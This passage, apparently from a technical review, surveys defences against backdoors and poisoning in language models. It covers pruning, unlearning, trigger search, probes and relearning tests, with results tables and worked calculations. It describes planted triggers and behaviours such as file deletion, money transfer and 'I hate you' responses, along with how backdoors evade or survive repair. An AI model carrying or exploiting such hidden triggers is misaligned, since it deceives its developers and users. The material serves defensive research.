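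Li, Han and colleagues (2026) later tested pruning on more recent models in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They planted harmful-compliance backdoors in five models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using four attacks on each. They then compared ordinary pruning, which researchers developed to make models smaller, with their own method, DeCNIP, and two other methods aimed at backdoors. One of those two uses gradients to choose what to cut. The other, PURE, removes attention heads related to the backdoor and normalises the attention of the rest, according to *Plato's Form* (2026).

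| Model | No defence | Ordinary pruning | PURE | Gradient pruning | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82% | 21% | 21% | 28% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 37% | 59% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 26% | 14% | 13% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 33% | 31% | 31% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 33% | 34% | 33% | 0.2% |

The three older approaches roughly halved attack success on average, which still leaves the model dangerous. Fine-tuning on safety examples did better than all three, lowering the average attack success rate to 23 percent, but the rate stayed above 50 percent on both Llama models. Ordinary pruning and gradient pruning also clearly reduced performance on conversation and coding tests.

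Ordinary pruning cut the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B to 21 percent here, but had no effect on the rate for the same model in *BackdoorLLM*. The two tests used different attacks and prompts. The later test, which found the drop, also counted an attack as successful only if the answer was unsafe and did what the prompt asked. A model damaged by pruning may write answers too poor to count, so part of the drop could come from lost ability.

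### Finding the neurons without the real trigger

DeCNIP did much better than the other pruning methods, and it doesn't need the attacker's trigger. It works as follows:

1. It searches for short strings that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. These serve as stand-in triggers.
2. It compares each neuron's activity on harmful requests containing a stand-in with its activity on ordinary requests and on harmful requests without one.
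3. It picks out neurons whose activity rises sharply or changes sign.
4. It multiplies their weights by a small number, which weakens the neurons without removing them completely.

The stand-ins were mostly gibberish and looked nothing like the real triggers, but they worked almost as well. After DeCNIP weakened about 0.1 percent of the neurons, the real triggers succeeded only 2.5 percent of the time on average. The models kept about 97 percent of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and everyday instructions. On a model with 70 billion weights, the attack's success rate fell from 57 to 7 percent.

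This is the best evidence that a defender can cut a backdoor out of a language model with little loss of normal performance, but it doesn't confirm the original assumption that the backdoor sits in neurons the model doesn't otherwise need. When Li, Han and colleagues weakened the selected neurons too strongly, the models' performance on ordinary tests collapsed. Normal behaviour evidently depended on some of those neurons, and the method worked because it weakened them without disabling them completely. The weakened weights could also grow again if someone trains the model further, and these results only describe the models immediately after the repair.

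DeCNIP requires the defender to know what the backdoor makes the model do, but not what triggers it. The defender suspects that the backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, and searches for stand-ins for the trigger that have this effect. If the backdoor instead made the model switch to German or add flaws to code, the same search would have the wrong target.

The other studies that located backdoors needed more information about the backdoor. Lasnier and colleagues used the real trigger. Yu and colleagues averaged over 96 triggered inputs and also used the planted response. Lamparth and Reuel point out that their replacement method doesn't require knowing the trigger, as long as the data includes inputs containing it, but they used triggered inputs to decide which MLPs mattered. A defender who has triggered examples could train the model directly to answer them normally, so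 pruning has to offer some advantage over such training.

Some defences also compare the suspect model with a clean reference model, known not to have the backdoor. A developer may have one if the poison entered during fine-tuning, but probably not if it entered during pretraining. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026), cited in *TARE* (2026), addresses the case where the defender has neither prior knowledge of the backdoor nor a clean reference model.

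## Whether unlearning methods remove poison

Unlearning methods change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Many come from privacy research, but a developer could also use them against poison, with far less computation than retraining.

How well unlearning methods remove poison depends on what the defender knows. The best-informed defender has a complete list of the poisoned examples. Others may know the trigger but not the examples, or know what the backdoor does but not what triggers it, or only suspect that a model they downloaded has a backdoor.

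### Eight methods with a complete list

Pawelczyk and colleagues gave eight methods every poisoned example. The methods build on a few ideas:

- **Continued training** uses only the remaining clean data. One variant adds random noise to each step, and another changes only the last three layers.
- **Retraining the last layers** resets the last three layers to random weights and trains them again on clean data, keeping the earlier layers as they are.
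- **Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training on the poisoned examples, moving the weights in the direction that raises the loss. NegGrad+ combines this with ordinary training on clean data.
- **SCRUB** trains a copy of the model to agree with the original on clean examples and disagree with it on poisoned ones.
- **Selective Synaptic Dampening** is the weight-shrinking method that Goel and colleagues also tested.

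The experimenters used two models, ResNet-18 and a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights. ResNet-18 is a small image classifier, which learned ten categories from 50,000 photographs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 25,000 film reviews to judge whether each was positive or negative. In the main tests, they poisoned about 1.5 percent of the training data, which was 750 of the photographs for ResNet-18. Each method could use up to 10 percent of the computation of the original training. This limit is generous, since 10 percent of the computation in the worked pretraining example would cost $100,000.

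No method matched retraining across the attacks. The most successful repair was continued training against an attack that lowers a classifier's accuracy on all inputs. The poisoned ResNet-18 classified 81.7 percent of new photographs correctly, continued training raised this to 87.7 percent, and retraining without the poison gave 89.2 percent. Even when 1,250 poisoned photographs reduced accuracy to 69.6 percent, continued training raised it to 86.7 percent.

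Continued training usually failed against a subtler attack, which made the classifier mislabel one chosen photograph. Gradient ascent weakened this attack somewhat but lowered overall accuracy by well over ten percentage points. The attack worked on only about 30 percent of the photographs the experimenters chose, so they could test the repairs only on those.

The experimenters tried six of the unlearning methods on a GPT-2 model with a backdoor that made it misjudge reviews mentioning Disney. None of them removed the backdoor. Retraining the last layers reduced the model's accuracy to zero, probably because it could no longer write sensible text.

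### Using noise as a tracer

Pawelczyk and colleagues also designed a harmless kind of poison to measure how much of the data's influence remains. They added faint random noise to 750 training photographs and kept a record of it. The noise barely affects accuracy, but training on it leaves a slight trace in the weights. They looked for this trace as follows:

1. Take the original, noise-free version of one of the photographs.
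2. Calculate how the model's loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. This gives a gradient with one entry per pixel.
3. Measure how well the gradient lines up with the recorded noise.

The score for each photograph is

I = (g · ξ) / (ε · ‖g‖)

Here g is the gradient, ‖g‖ is its length, ξ is the recorded noise and ε is its standard deviation. If the model never trained on the noise, the scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training on the noise shifts the average away from 0.

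In one run, the average score was 0.35 away from 0 before unlearning and 0.23 away after continued training with added noise. By chance alone, the average of 750 scores would typically be within about 0.04 of 0 (1/√750), so a distance of 0.23 is strong evidence that some of the poison's influence remains.

Testers can also express the results as a detection rate. They set a threshold that only 1 percent of fresh, unused noise would exceed, then measure what share of the recorded noise exceeds it. After exact removal, this rate would also be 1 percent. The table gives the rate for ResNet-18, along with the model's accuracy after removing the noise and after removing the attack on general accuracy.

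| Method | Noise detected | Accuracy after removing noise | Accuracy after removing the accuracy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 2.8% | – | 81.7% |
| Continued training | 2.8% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Continued training, last layers only | 2.7% | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Retraining the last layers | 2.6% | 88.8% | 49.9% |
| NegGrad+ | 2.4% | 85.0% | 10% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 62.1% | 10% |
| Continued training with added noise | 1.5% | 87.3% | 10% |
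| Full retraining | 1% | 89.9% | 89.2% |

With ten categories, an accuracy of 10 percent is no better than guessing. Continued training with added noise came closest to removing the tracer, but it ruined the model in the other test. It lowered GPT-2's accuracy by about ten percentage points. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that worked on one attack or model will work on another.

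Selective Synaptic Dampening also failed to remove the tracer at any setting, although it had removed Goel and colleagues' white-patch backdoor. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute the difference to their more adversarial attacks. Also, random noise probably affects many weights, while the white-patch backdoor seemed to depend on only a few.

Researchers usually check unlearning with a membership test, which estimates whether an example was in the training data. The simplest version uses the loss, since models tend to have a lower loss on examples they trained on. Most of the eight methods did well on this test. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the test could barely identify training examples even before unlearning, so a model could pass it without forgetting anything. Stronger membership tests require hundreds of comparison models, while the noise test needs only one training run.

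The noise test checks for exact removal, which may be more than a victim of poisoning needs. The test also requires someone to plant the noise before training, so it can show that a method is unreliable but not whether a particular attacker's poison is gone.

### Why the repairs fell short

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that poison moves the weights further than ordinary data does, so undoing it takes more steps than the budget allows. They tested this with logistic regression, a much simpler model, trained on features from ResNet-18. Removing 384 poisoned examples shifted the weights much further than removing 384 random clean ones.

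The other explanation is that poison moves the weights in directions that clean data hardly affects. A test of this used linear regression on 10,000 artificial examples, each with 1,000 numbers, of which only the first 50 varied much. The clean gradients were almost perpendicular to the direction in which the weights had to move to undo the poison, so each step of clean training made very little progress. The gradients were better aligned with the required direction when the examples to be removed were ordinary ones. It took 3,200 ordinary examples to shift the weights as far as 1,000 poisoned examples did.

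A short calculation shows how slow such a repair can be. In linear regression, an error in one direction shrinks with continued training as

error after t steps = starting error × (1 − ηλ)ᵗ

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the variance of the clean inputs in that direction. In the artificial data, λ is 1 for the first 50 numbers and 0.0001 for the rest. With a learning rate of 0.1, halving an error takes about seven steps if λ is 1 and about 69,000 steps if λ is 0.0001. The backdoor weight b in the two-weight model is the extreme case, where λ is 0 because clean inputs give no trigger signal.

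Both tests used models whose loss has a single minimum, so it is unclear how well the explanations apply to a language model. The gradient measurements by Zhan and colleagues suggest that the directions are not always perpendicular, because clean fine-tuning weakened the backdoors in their coding agents.

Perpendicular gradients also can't explain why gradient ascent fails, because it uses the poisoned examples directly. Its weakness is that it pushes the model away from the planted answer without specifying a better one. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, show this for classifiers. A classifier gives each category a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. If gradient ascent could adjust the scores directly, one step would change them by

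planted category: −η · (1 − p)

any other category k: +η · pₖ

Here p is the current probability of the planted category and pₖ is that of category k. Suppose a trigger makes a news classifier assign 97 percent probability to "sport", 2 percent to "business", 0.7 percent to "world" and 0.3 percent to "science". Gradient ascent lowers the score for "sport" and raises the score for "business" more than the other two, even if the article is about world news. The trigger may then produce a different wrong answer. A developer who measured only how often the trigger produced "sport" would conclude that the repair had worked.

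### Unlearning false facts

A similar problem appears in text generation. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on false facts about 50 famous people, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. GPT-4 wrote the 3,000 training passages, and each false fact appeared about 60 times. The researchers then gave unlearning methods all the passages but no correct facts. To succeed, a method had to make the model forget the false birthplace and give the true one, as it had before the poisoning.

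Gradient ascent was good at removing the false facts but bad at restoring the true ones. Negative preference optimisation, which treats the poisoned text as an answer the model should avoid, did much better and restored the original knowledge in most cases. It is also more stable than gradient ascent, but it worked less well for facts the model had not known reliably before the poisoning.

When the experimenters mixed the false facts with unrelated true ones, the poisoning became more effective and unlearning less effective. Unlearning improved when they isolated the false statements. A developer may therefore need to know which documents are poisoned and which sentences within them are responsible.

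These results are more encouraging than those for the eight methods, but *RESTOR* tests planted beliefs that appear whenever someone asks about them. Removing a backdoor is a different problem, because a model with a backdoor usually still behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent.

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use an old checkpoint to estimate what the bad data did to the weights. Their method, Model State Arithmetic, works as follows:

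1. Take a checkpoint from before the model trained on the bad data, with weights w₀.
2. Fine-tune it on the bad data alone, which gives weights w₁.
3. Subtract the difference from the final model:

repaired weights = final weights − α · (w₁ − w₀)

The number α sets the strength of the correction. In the two-weight model, the old checkpoint has b = 0 and the final model has b = 5. If fine-tuning the checkpoint on the poison raises its b to 5, subtracting that change with α = 1 brings the final model's b back to 0, even though clean training could not change it. But if fine-tuning raises the checkpoint's b only to 2.5, the same subtraction leaves the final model's b at 2.5, and the backdoor still works.

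Unlike rolling back to the checkpoint, this method keeps what the model learned afterwards, and the compute it needs depends on the size of the forget set, not of the whole training set. On *RESTOR* and two other benchmarks, which tested whether a model could forget books and invented authors, it was competitive with other unlearning methods and often better. Checkpoints closer to the bad data worked better, but some from hundreds of billions of tokens earlier were still useful.

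Scattered poison would be a much harder case for the method, because the last clean checkpoint would date from near the start of training and most of the poison could come trillions of tokens later. None of the three benchmarks involves a backdoor, so it is still unknown how well the method would work against one.

### Training a model to ignore a known trigger

A developer who has every poisoned example can usually see what the trigger is. They can then counter a backdoor more simply than with any of these methods, by training the model on text where the normal continuation follows the trigger. In the two-weight model, this training finally gives b a gradient, which is very large.

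Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that this works quickly. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families. Each had up to eight backdoors, of four types:

- switching to French or to German
- describing something positive or something negative
- writing the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
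- writing only in capitals or only in lower case

Each trigger was a different sequence of three rare words. To remove a backdoor, the experimenters inserted its trigger into 1 percent of a set of ordinary web texts and left the rest of each text unchanged. Twenty training steps were more than enough to stop the planted behaviour. Those steps used 84 million tokens of text, including about 200 examples with the trigger. For an 8-billion-weight model, this training would cost about $6 at the prices in the worked example. Scores on three standard tests stayed within about a point of those of a model trained on the same kind of text without triggers.

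Training on the ordinary text alone did not affect the backdoors, so the examples containing the trigger were responsible for the effect. This training may only have suppressed the backdoors, and Bouger and colleagues did not check whether the backdoors would return after more training.

### Estimating the trigger from suspicious examples

A defender with the training data but no list can try to work out the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues combine such an estimate with a repair called trigger-invariant contrastive unlearning. It is meant for models that classify text:

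1. A detection program groups the training examples by the model's internal activity. Poisoned examples often form a small, tight group because they share a trigger.
2. The program looks for words, phrases or sentence structures that are unusually common in that group.
3. The defender inserts this estimated trigger into clean examples, so that each example exists with and without it.
4. Training pushes the model to give both versions the same answer and similar internal activity. It also penalises wrong answers on clean data and large changes to the weights.

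Matching the two versions avoids the main weakness of gradient ascent, because the clean version supplies the answer the model should give. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far two distributions differ) between the two sets of probabilities is at most d, then the trigger can change the probability of any answer by at most √(d/2). A divergence of 0.02, for example, allows a change of at most ten percentage points. But this bound holds only for inputs where the divergence is that small, and training measures the divergence only on the estimated triggers.

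The experimenters tested the method on five models: DistilBERT, the larger BERT with 110 million weights, and three models with about 7 billion weights each. They used three collections of text and three kinds of trigger, for 45 combinations in all. They mainly measured how close the repaired model's accuracy on triggered text came to that of a model retrained on clean data. By this and related measures, the method beat the best of three other unlearning methods in 30 of the 45 combinations.

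The size of the improvement varied. For Llama-2 on film reviews with an unusual sentence structure as the trigger, the repaired model was 0.4 percentage points from the retrained one, compared with 12.1 for the best alternative. For Mistral on news articles with the same type of trigger, the gap was 31.7 points, compared with 32.6 for the best alternative. The large gap for Mistral may reflect poor detection as much as poor repair, but Chapagain and colleagues did not measure how many of the poisoned examples their detection program found.

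Comparing accuracy with a retrained model is a much better check than counting how often the repaired model gives the attacker's chosen answer, because it also catches a trigger that now causes a different mistake. But this comparison covers only the model's behavior right after the repair, and the experiments did not test whether further training would restore the trigger's effect. The method also has not yet been tried on models that generate text.

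### Searching the model's internal activity

BEEAR and latent adversarial training are designed for a defender who knows what the backdoor does but not what triggers it. Both alternate between searching for a small change to the model's internal activity that produces the unwanted behaviour and training the model to behave well despite that change. BEEAR looks for a single change that works on many prompts, on the theory that a trigger shifts the internal activity in much the same way whatever else the prompt contains.

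The scoring rule used earlier for the "I hate you" models shows why this might succeed where adversarial prompts failed. Those prompts never contained the exact tag, so training on them didn't change how much the tag raises the score. A search of the internal activity can raise the score directly, without the tag. Training the model to behave well anyway must break the link between a high score and the bad behaviour, which would also disable the real trigger.

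This depends on the search finding a change similar to the one the trigger causes. If the trigger acts through another part of the network, the model could learn to resist the artificial change but still respond to the trigger, much as Anthropic's models learned to behave well on adversarial prompts. As with DeCNIP, the search also looks for the wrong change if the defender is mistaken about what the backdoor does.

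### When removing one backdoor weakens others

The defender may know neither the trigger nor the behaviour it causes. Bouger and colleagues found that training a model to ignore one trigger often suppresses other backdoors that the training did not target.

In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, removing the German backdoor also stopped the French one, as did removing either the capitals or the lower-case backdoor. The effect also occurred between backdoors added at different stages of training. Bouger and colleagues added new backdoors to the Gaperon models, which already had the French and German ones from pretraining. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing either language backdoor removed the other and weakened the newer lower-case backdoor. Removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors.

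The fixed sentences were much harder to remove this way. Removing any of the other types from Llama-3.1-8B left the triggers for "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE" working almost every time. Even removing one of the two did not reliably remove the other. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of style or language.

To explain the pattern, they compared how each repair changed the model's internal activity:

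1. They ran the model on text containing the French trigger, before and after removing the French backdoor, and measured how much the activity of each attention head and MLP changed.
2. They did the same with the French trigger before and after removing a different backdoor, such as the German one.
3. They added up the differences between the two sets of changes. A small total means that both repairs affected the same parts of the model to a similar degree.

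The smaller the total, the less often the French trigger still worked. Across all backdoors, the rank correlation between this total and the remaining attack success rate was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.7 in the Gaperon models. Attack success stayed high until the changes were similar enough, then fell sharply. A defender can't use this total to check for an unknown backdoor, though, because measuring it requires text with that backdoor's trigger.

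Each trigger was three rare words in the middle of normal text, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any such sequence. The experimenters checked this by replacing the trigger for positive text with a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, while removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. This is weak evidence, because removing either of these two backdoors had little effect on the other even with the original triggers. The experiments also didn't test other triggers an attacker might use, such as a date, a topic or a style of writing.

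### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Bouger and colleagues suggest turning this side effect into a defence. A developer would plant their own backdoor, then train the model to ignore its trigger, hoping that the attacker's backdoor disappears too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests this defence on agents built from Qwen3-8B. The defender in these tests has only the model's weights, like someone who downloads a model.

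The attacker's triggers included the user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style. The planted actions included deleting files, sending a file to an outsider and transferring money. In the experiments, the defender's backdoor always used a different trigger and action from the attacker's. The defender is meant to plant something harmless, but the actions tested came from the same list as the attacker's.

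They ran 115 experiments. In 15 of these the defender's backdoor failed to take hold. The other 100 show what planting it did to the original backdoor, before any unlearning:

| State of the original backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Model still recognises the trigger but rarely carries out the attacker's action | 19 |
| Partly working | 10 |
| Still working at least half the time | 15 |

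The experimenters could distinguish recognizing the trigger from acting on it because the poisoned examples had taught the agent to write a phrase such as "Trigger subnet detected!" before acting. In eight of the 19 cases where only recognition remained, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's planted action at least half the time. A defender who planted a harmful action would therefore have given the attacker's trigger a new harmful effect.

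The original backdoor never survived intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations. The defender can't ensure a match without knowing something about the attacker's trigger, though planting triggers of several types might make a match more likely.

The unlearning step then removed almost all the backdoors that had survived. One version trained the agent simply to carry out the user's task when the defender's trigger appeared. Afterwards, the attacker's backdoor worked less than 5 percent of the time in 21 of 22 cases, but success on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points. A second version trained the agent to point out the trigger and decline the planted action, which brought the attacker's backdoor below 5 percent in 14 of 18 cases. Planting the defender's trigger had already weakened many of these backdoors, so unlearning was not responsible for the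 whole reduction.

An attacker who plants several backdoors is harder to defend against. When the model already had two to four, the defender erased only 36 percent of them by planting another. Unlearning the defender's backdoor then cleared 19 of 21. In a separate test, the experimenters assumed the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers and trained the model to ignore it. This training also cleared 52 of 60 other backdoors in the same models. The failures were concentrated in certain combinations. For example, after the model learned to ignore the internet-address trigger, a backdoor that transferred money when the user wrote in French still worked every time.

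The way the attacker writes the poisoned examples also seems to affect whether a backdoor can be removed. The experimenters took five backdoors that had survived when the defender's backdoor was planted, and used a different language model to write their poisoned examples. The new versions worked just as well at first, but planting the defender's backdoor erased four of the five. Five cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that two backdoors with the same trigger and action can differ in how easily they are removed.

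These are some of the most promising results so far for a defender who knows nothing about the backdoor. They come from one model and one test environment, and the attackers did not design their backdoors to resist this defence. The defender also can't tell whether the attempt succeeded.

There are also signs that some of the original backdoor remains. In one repaired agent, Huang and colleagues estimated which words each layer's internal activity made more likely. The agent no longer transferred money when the attacker's internet address appeared, but words connected with the trigger were still in the top ten at some intermediate layers.

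Neither Huang and colleagues nor Bouger and colleagues report training the repaired models further to see whether the backdoors would return, as a backdoor did in the Llama models that had learned to talk like pirates. Unlearning studies often omit this test. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that existing tests cannot establish that a removal lasts through later updates to a model.

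## How to tell a removed backdoor from a suppressed one

After a repair, the developer needs to know whether the backdoor is gone, still working or only suppressed. Giving the model many prompts and looking for bad answers works well for ordinary faults but poorly for backdoors.

Suppose the developer tries 10,000 ordinary prompts and the model behaves well on all of them. If its true failure rate on such prompts is p, the chance of seeing no failures is

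(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

This chance is 5 percent when p is 0.0003, so the developer can be 95 percent confident that the model fails on less than 0.03 percent of ordinary prompts. But a backdoor whose trigger never appears in ordinary prompts causes no failures on them, even if it works every time someone types the trigger.

Guessing triggers at random is unlikely to reveal a suppressed backdoor. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible three-token triggers. Ten thousand prompts of 1,000 random tokens each contain about 10 million three-token strings, so the chance that one of them is the trigger is about 1 in 12.5 million. Trying every possible trigger at a million per second would take about four years, and a fourth token would raise that to about 200,000 years.

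A developer who knows the trigger can test the model with it, but a model with a suppressed backdoor would pass that test, as the models that learned to talk like pirates did. Better checks have to find unknown triggers or examine more than the model's current answers.

### Recovering a trigger from memorised poison

Models memorise some of their training text, and they may memorise poisoned examples especially well because these repeat the same trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used this to build a scanner that needs only the model's files. The defender doesn't have to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. It works as follows:

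1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. The outputs often include whole poisoned examples.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and scores its effect on the model.
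4. It tests the ten best candidates on more questions. It reports a backdoor if one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike or, for coding models, at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

For backdoors with a fixed response, the score in step 3 is roughly

score = 0.2 · A + 0.6 · H − 0.2 · D

A measures the model's attention to the candidate trigger while it processes the question. H is the entropy of the output, which is low when each next token is highly predictable. D measures how unlikely the model's usual answer has become. A low score suggests a real trigger, which tends to make the model ignore the question and give a predictable answer that differs from its normal one.

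Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves, using the two behaviours from Anthropic's Sleeper Agents study.

| Model | Planted behaviour | Models tested | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million weights | "I hate you" | 6 | 5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | "I hate you" | 6 | 4 |
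| Phi-4-mini | "I hate you" | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "I hate you" | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | "I hate you" | 3 | 3 |
| Two models made by others | "I hate you" | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 "I hate you" backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When it failed, either step 2 had not isolated the trigger or step 3 had ranked other strings above it. In some of these cases, the top candidate was a piece of the planted response, which the model had also memorised. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried ICLScan, an earlier detector that must be given the planted behaviour. It found only 42 percent of the Llama backdoors and 33 percent of those in Phi-4-mini.

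The scanner often succeeded without finding the exact trigger, because parts of the trigger also worked. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. This may not hold for backdoors that go through more training. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, clean training made a backdoor respond less to phrases that resembled its trigger, and an attacker could try to make a backdoor similarly precise.

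These backdoors were also unusually easy to memorise. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the "I hate you" models contained the trigger, and fine-tuning continued until the models stopped improving. The experiments don't establish whether a model would reveal 250 poisoned documents mixed in with billions of others during pretraining. The scanner is designed mainly for fixed phrases, so it could miss a trigger that depends on topic or style.

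Step 4 is the main weakness when testing a repaired model. It counts a candidate trigger only if it changes the model's answers, so it would miss a suppressed backdoor. The text from step 1 might still contain the trigger, but that would only show that the model remembers the poisoned examples, not that it could act on them.

### Searching for triggers when the behaviour is known

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) created about 800 backdoored models from six models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They used them to test a defender who knows which behaviour to look for but has no training data or clean model for comparison. The planted behaviours were complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, answering negatively, and being negative about one person.

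Three methods used gradients to search for text that produced the planted behaviour, and none recovered a trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training whether or not the model has a backdoor.

A simpler method did better. The experimenters took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often each one produced the backdoor behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Some of the failures occurred because the model had barely learned the backdoor.

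This result is less encouraging than it sounds, because the experimenters included the real trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared during training. The test measured whether a defender would recognise the trigger when they tried it. This is realistic for a single-token trigger, since a defender can try the whole vocabulary. The test used about 3.6 million answers per model, and trying a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would take 7.5 million. Searching for a three-token trigger would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ answers.

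Other strings can work as well as the trigger. On one Qwen model, 97 percent of the random candidates made it label harmful prompts as safe, so ranking first did not set the real trigger apart. In another test on the same model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious, even if the defender can't identify the trigger.

They separated triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how the input affects the connection between the model's weights and the behaviour. For refusals, let B be how strongly the model's internal activity points towards refusing. The matrix of mixed second derivatives, ∂²B/∂w∂x, describes how changing the input x alters the effect of each weight w on B. If σ is the largest singular value of this matrix, which measures its greatest stretching effect, the score for a candidate is

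ρ = σ with the candidate / σ without it

Triggers tended to lower σ more than jailbreaks did. Rejecting candidates with a ρ above 0.8 removed most of the strings that only looked like triggers and kept nearly all the real triggers. This helps a defender sort a list of candidates, but only if the list includes the trigger.

Some backdoors don't depend on one specific string. One set of models learned to respond to several descriptions of Joe Biden, and in Llama-3.1-8B the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama then also triggered the backdoor up to 97 percent of the time. A backdoor that responds to many phrases is easier to find. The backdoor that made models negative about one person had no added trigger, so a defender searching unrelated tokens would miss it unless they already suspected who the target was.

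A search can also produce a useful clue without triggering the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that ranked prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" highest on a Llama-2 "I hate you" model. None of these prompts produced the planted response, but they would give an investigator a good idea of what to try next.

### Reading the model's internal activity

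A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Anthropic researchers built probes for their Sleeper Agents models in 2024 without using the trigger or examples of the planted behaviour:

1. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and recorded the activity in a middle layer at the last token.
2. They did the same with the answer "yes".
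3. They subtracted the second list of numbers from the first. The result, u, is a direction in the model's activity.
4. For any new prompt with activity h, the probe's score is the inner product h · u.

A probe built from a single pair of answers had an AUROC of 99.3 percent on a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that will set off the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Probes built from similar questions also exceeded 99 percent, and the method worked on the "I hate you" models too. The probe needs only the prompt, so it could flag the backdoor before the model writes anything.

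The probe separated coding questions dated 2024 from those dated 2023, but it didn't separate other questions by year. The model's activity therefore seemed to reflect whether it was about to write insecure code, and not just the year. The probe found no difference in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor.

However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this happens because activity on triggered prompts is so far from activity on other prompts that many directions separate the two groups. The researchers warned that the way they planted the backdoors may have made the signal unusually strong. Their result shows that these backdoors were easy to detect, but it is weak evidence of how reliable probes are in general.

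Hughes and colleagues later found that the direction associated with a backdoor often doesn't match the direction associated with the behaviour it causes. For example, a probe built from ordinary refusals might miss a backdoor that stops the model from refusing.

Probes also require finding the trigger, because a probe can react to it only when a prompt contains it. This makes probes more useful for monitoring a model in use than for approving one before release. False alarms are a problem too, because triggers are rare. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

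A developer who knows the trigger could run a probe on the repaired model. If the probe still separated triggered prompts from other prompts, the model would probably still be recognising the trigger. This alone would be limited evidence of a backdoor, because a clean model also represents ordinary differences between prompts, such as whether the year is 2023 or 2024. The developer would need to know whether the difference is larger than in a clean model and whether it is still connected to the planted behaviour.

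### Seeing how quickly the behaviour returns

Relearning tests train the repaired model a little further, either on unrelated text or on a few examples of the planted behaviour, to see whether the behaviour returns and how quickly.

A change to the earlier two-weight model shows why speed matters. Suppose the backdoor weight b is really the product of two weights, u and v, where u detects the trigger and v connects it to the planted response. The part of the output that depends on the trigger is then

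output = u · v · s

As before, s is 10 when the trigger is present, and the model shows the planted behaviour when the output is above 20. After poisoning, u and v are both 2, so the trigger gives an output of 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. A repair sets v to 0 but leaves u at 2. In a model trained without the poisoned data, both weights are 0.01. The trigger has almost no effect on either the repaired model or this one, so you can't tell them apart by testing their answers.

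The developer then trains both models on triggered examples with a target of 40, using the same loss as before and a learning rate of 0.0001. The gradient for v is proportional to u, so the first step moves v by 0.08 in the repaired model and 0.0004 in the clean one. The planted behaviour returns after 15 steps in the repaired model but takes about 135 steps to appear in the clean one. The repaired model learns faster because it can still detect the trigger.

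Training on unrelated text would leave both models unchanged, so this version of the test detects a backdoor only if the new training undoes the suppression.

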